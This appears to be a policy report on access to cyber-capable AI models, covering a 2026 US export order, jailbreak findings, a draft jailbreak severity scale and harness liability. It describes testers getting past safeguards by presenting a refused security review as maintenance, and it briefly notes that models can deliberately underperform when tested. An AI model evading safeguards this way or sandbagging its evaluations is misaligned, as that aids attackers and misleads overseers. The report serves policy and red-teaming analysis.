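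Project Glasswing's partners used the time to find flaws, reporting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The partners' total comes from a survey of only some of them, and they classified their findings differently. It also counts all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed, and can't show how many more flaws a wider release would have uncovered or how many attackers that release would have helped.

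OpenAI's position lies between Saxe's and Anthropic's original one. It wants to admit many defenders but verify them first. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". OpenAI was then opening its programme to federal, state and local government, but it still sets the criteria for access and decides who meets them.

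High prices can exclude defenders as effectively as vetting can. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to access, training and support for essential services, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

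Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA after the Hugging Face breach that providers should keep their safeguards but replace general refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which means deciding which customers may do which kinds of work. Daybreak's two tiers and Anthropic's three move toward this, and they bring the companies' approaches closer than they were in April. Anthropic now expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify for its first tier, while OpenAI has reserved Astra's full security abilities for a few testers.

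OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how much access individuals should get. OpenAI considers them for both of its tiers, while Anthropic admits them only to Defense Access. Independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies miss, and under Anthropic's rule they can't get its models' help with authorised penetration tests. But an individual has no employer to confirm what the work is for, and it is easier to invent a person than a company with a record of security work.

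Critics of Anthropic's first release objected more to Anthropic setting the limits than to the limits themselves. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, that the public was relying on the judgment of a few private actors who were not accountable to it. More detailed tiers require those companies to make more of these judgments. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government only for Specialized Access, its least restricted tier.

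## What happens when a government restricts a model but not the harnesses around it?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them, overriding the company's judgment about who could use them. It did not restrict the harnesses that customers ran the models in. The restriction lasted 18 days and started a dispute over how to measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak.

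### From release to reversal

Anthropic released the two models, which differ only in their safeguards, on 9 June, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported. Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden work.

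Testers had found narrower ways past the safeguards. SC Media reports that AISI took a few hours to bypass the launch safeguards for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, AISI had extended the method to harmful tool requests over several steps, but it never got the model to complete a long malicious task. AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing window.

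Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported another bypass, and their report reached the White House. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that several media outlets reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials, who also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. The government has not confirmed Jassy's role. According to S&P Global, the official in charge of export controls declined to confirm or deny it when a member of Congress asked. CyberScoop also mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model.

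On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because it applied export controls to access as well as to the models themselves. Without that extension, the order would have had little effect on API customers, who never receive the model itself.

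The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American defenders.

Security experts objected within two days. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 had signed an open letter by Sunday evening. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group, which argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the number of supporters later passed 100. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, described the order as an apparently significant new use of export-control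 powers.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted the approved users more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers.

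Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product ends up with the wrong people. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

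Researchers at CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, had by then tested Fable 5's original safeguards and a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account, but the government's decision is consistent with it. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

### What the order stopped

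The order, a single letter to Anthropic, ended all outside use of the two models. Claude Code, Cursor and every private harness lost access at the same moment, because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. No government could cut off an open-weight model this way once people had downloaded it.

The order did not stop customers from connecting their harnesses to other models, including Anthropic's older ones, which stayed on sale. They didn't need a better harness to do the work in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities.

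Replacements for a Mythos model were much weaker at harder work, such as building exploits for a browser engine. But Fable 5's safeguards were already supposed to block that work, and only vetted organisations had Mythos 5. Apart from any misuse by those organisations, the order withheld from attackers only what they could have extracted from Fable 5 with a jailbreak.

Restricting harnesses directly would have been difficult. The closest precedent is from 2013, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, later helped renegotiate the wording. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the original wording was broad enough to cover vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and that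 winning exemptions for defenders took years. A rule on harnesses would face the same problem, because a definition that covered an attacker's harness would probably also cover Cochise and DeepSec.

### What did the bypass add?

Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, says the researchers gave the models open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. The researchers turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

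The bypass made a large difference to Fable 5 with its safeguards on, which went from refusing a job to doing it, but Anthropic says it added nothing to what anyone could already get elsewhere. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested produced the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

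The second comparison measures harm better, because an attacker refused by one model can use another. The first still matters as a warning, because if researchers could get past the safeguards on an easy job within days, somebody might get past them on a hard one.

Anthropic's tests show that these particular findings gave an attacker nothing new, but not what the same technique would have produced on a harder target, because a flaw that every model finds doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos models. Stamos likewise told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. According to him, only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

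Critics of the open letter included Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, who said that its statements contradicted each other. It is somewhat inconsistent to argue both that defenders badly need a model and that its worrying ability is available everywhere. But Fable 5 could be no better than its rivals at the task in Amazon's report and still be better at other defensive work.

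Moussouris argued that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, because a model that repairs code has to recognise what is wrong with it. Anthropic still trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which supports her point that blocking this behaviour hurts defenders.

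Counting successful jailbreaks would not have settled the dispute either. Riegler and colleagues had a group of very small models generate 225 attacks on each of two older commercial models, asking for help with explosives, a phishing email or hacking. For each target model, an AI judge from the other target's developer scored the answers, and one researcher then read every answer the judge scored as a success.

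| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the AI judge counted as successful | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Attacks that produced usable harmful content, according to the human reader | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often counted Claude's structured refusals as compliance. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models without noticing the difference in harm.

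The figure of zero for Claude is less certain than the gap between Claude and GPT-4o. One person read each answer once and kept no record of individual decisions. Two automated graders using a published scoring method rated 4.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful, compared with 44.0% and 42.7% of GPT-4o's.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

On 2 July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria and runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each step is supposed to be several times as serious as the one before.

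| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

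An assessor scores the criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0.

Suppose a trick that anyone can find online gets Fable 5 to point out a simple mistake in any small program on the first attempt. The trick would score high on ease and discoverability and fairly high on breadth. The assessor then gives the same programs to an open-weight model with the same tools, which finds the same mistakes. The capability gain is 0, so the severity is also 0. Amazon's finding would probably also score 0 for severity if Anthropic's comparisons are right.

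At the other end, suppose a published prompt gets the model to write working exploits for fully updated browsers and to break into company networks, usually on the first try. No other available model or tool performs nearly as well, even in the same harness. The jailbreak gets the highest score on all four criteria and a severity of 4.

The same behaviour can rank lower on the scale as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming nothing else could find it then. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would add no capability.

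According to Riegler and colleagues, the draft gives a zero when a public tool gets an equivalent result within a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert input. The condition about the harness stops an assessor from crediting the jailbreak with what the harness contributes, or from explaining the jailbreak away with a better harness. These invented scores out of 100 show both errors:

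| | Plain harness | Specialist harness |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30 | 60 |
| Jailbroken model | 60 | 90 |

The jailbroken model leads the public model by 30 when both run in the same harness, whether plain or specialist. Someone who wants to play down the jailbreak could run only the public model in the specialist harness and report a gain of zero, while someone who wants to exaggerate it could run only the jailbroken model there and report a gain of 60.

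A relative scale has a weakness when several companies sell similar models. If one of them sells a capable model with poor safeguards, the scale rates jailbreaks of everyone else's models as less severe. Each provider can then cite the others' models to play down its own jailbreaks, while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. Anthropic also has an interest in a measure that would have made its June jailbreak look minor, though Amazon, whose researchers reported that jailbreak, is one of the partners working on the scale.

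### Who should assess the harness?

Riegler and colleagues argue that the June order treated a finding about a system as a finding about a model. Amazon's researchers had tested a model with particular prompts on a particular task, and some of the work was manual. Riegler and colleagues argue that if a system's capabilities depend on both the model and the harness, whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do should have to assess it, and that is often the person who builds the harness.

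They have in mind evaluators, companies that build products on models, hired attack testers and buyers who rely on test scores. All of them would have to say how much of a result came from the model and how much from the harness, and let others inspect the evaluation code. The distinction matters because, in the planted-bug experiment, a small model found almost nothing without the harness's conventional tools.

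If the duty had applied in June, someone would have had to run the same procedure on other companies' models before anyone treated the result as evidence about Fable 5. Moussouris says Amazon's researchers also tested Mythos and Opus. Anthropic published the comparison with models from OpenAI and China after the government had acted.

European law already contains part of the principle. As Riegler and colleagues read Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then give the company documentation and access for testing. Riegler and colleagues find the same idea in the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of a finished product even when it includes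 components made by others.

But the AI Act's main roles are provider, deployer, distributor and importer, and Riegler and colleagues argue that none of them clearly fits someone who builds a harness. They give three reasons why Article 25 may not apply:

- The duties begin when somebody places a system on the market or puts it into service. A testing team that builds a harness for its own use may never do either.
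- The rule on substantial modification assumes that there is already a high-risk system to modify. A general-purpose open-weight model may not count as one.
- Companies that build on general-purpose models have fairly light duties, mostly about information. None is a duty to find out what offensive abilities a harness draws out.

A July 2025 guideline from the European Commission doesn't cover harnesses. Riegler and colleagues report that under it, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building a harness involves no training, so by that test a harness that doubles a model's success rate counts for less than retraining that barely changes it. Even AgentFlow's week-long search wouldn't count, because it changed only the harness.

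The gap is probably smallest for a company that sells a finished product under its own name and largest for a research group that publishes code or a security team that keeps its harness in-house. Riegler and colleagues don't propose a new liability category or say who should pay when a harness causes harm. They accept that a court or regulator might stretch existing rules to cover harness builders.

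The EU's enforcement powers reach the model more easily than the harnesses around it. Since August 2026, according to Riegler and colleagues, the Commission has been able to demand information about the most powerful general-purpose models, test them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. Europe could therefore end up where the US government was in June 2026, with a report about a model and harness working together but a tool that works on the model.

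### The limits of a provider's own tests

A provider can't carry the whole duty because it can't test every harness. Let T be the set of harnesses the provider tries and H the set that anyone might build. The provider reports the best score it finds, but outsiders may do better:

max y(m,h) over T ≤ max y(m,h) over H

The inequality sets no upper limit on its right-hand side. Suppose a provider considers a model too dangerous to sell once it scores 80, and the model scores 70 with the provider's own best harness. An outside harness that adds 15 points would push the model past 80, while one that adds five would not. The provider's test doesn't show how many points an outside harness will add. Riegler and colleagues add that some models can deliberately underperform when tested.

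This is a good argument for restricting a model. A company or government that doesn't know how much others will get a model to do has a reason to keep it from them, particularly when nobody could recall it later. Riegler and colleagues concede this, although it counts against their emphasis on the harness. They use the same uncertainty to argue that a provider's test is not enough, because it can't account for harnesses that don't exist yet.

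The uncertainty also affects the severity scale. Capability gain is the difference between two scores, and each score is a lower bound. Suppose a jailbroken model scores 70 and the best public model scores 60. If a better harness adds five points to the first score and 20 to the second, the gain of ten becomes a deficit of five. If it adds 20 to the first and five to the second, the gain rises to 25. An assessor can therefore make no mistakes and still give a zero that turns out to be too low.

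Riegler and colleagues ask providers to publish their scores as lower bounds and to describe the harness, prompts and budget behind them. Providers should also keep monitoring how customers use models sold through an API, and test open-weight models especially hard before release. Independent testers need enough access and money to try harnesses that the provider didn't think of. Part of this resembles Anthropic's promise in June to give government evaluators earlier access to its models and their safeguards. More testers would make the scores more informative, but they would still be lower bounds on what a model can do.

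### Objections

Restrictions delay others from getting similar capabilities, as Riegler and colleagues accept. They think the delay is short for general offensive ability, and point out that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack simulation in two of ten attempts within weeks of Mythos Preview completing it in three of ten. But the later results on exploits suggest they underestimate the delay. In November, two open-weight models in a harness designed for long runs were still well behind Mythos Preview.

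Time is also useful only if defenders can work during it. Under Project Glasswing, selected defenders had the restricted model while most attackers did not. The June order cut both groups off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for two weeks before the government restored access for some defenders. Foreign defenders waited longer. A Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the United States should want its allies to secure their critical infrastructure, particularly in countries like Japan, where US bases depend on local power, water and communications.

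Another objection is that building a good harness requires expertise, so restricting the model still stops the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues agree that their harness took months of work and specialist knowledge. They reply that policy on offensive AI targets states and organised criminals, who have such skills, and that everyone else can use a harness once somebody publishes it.

That reply covers only some of the attackers. The lone hacktivist in Anthropic's September report apparently belonged to neither group, and governments have good reason to worry about people like that. A published harness helps such people less if the model they can get is too weak for the job. Riegler and colleagues decided to release their attack framework openly because they thought it would help independent testers more than attackers, but to withhold the harmful answers it had produced.

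Attackers will also ignore any duty to assess their harnesses. Riegler and colleagues accept this and say it is why restrictions on models remain necessary. Their proposal would improve the evidence that governments and buyers act on. In June, it might have given the Commerce Department a comparison of Fable 5 with its competitors before the order went out, but it would not have stopped anyone from building a harness for an attack.
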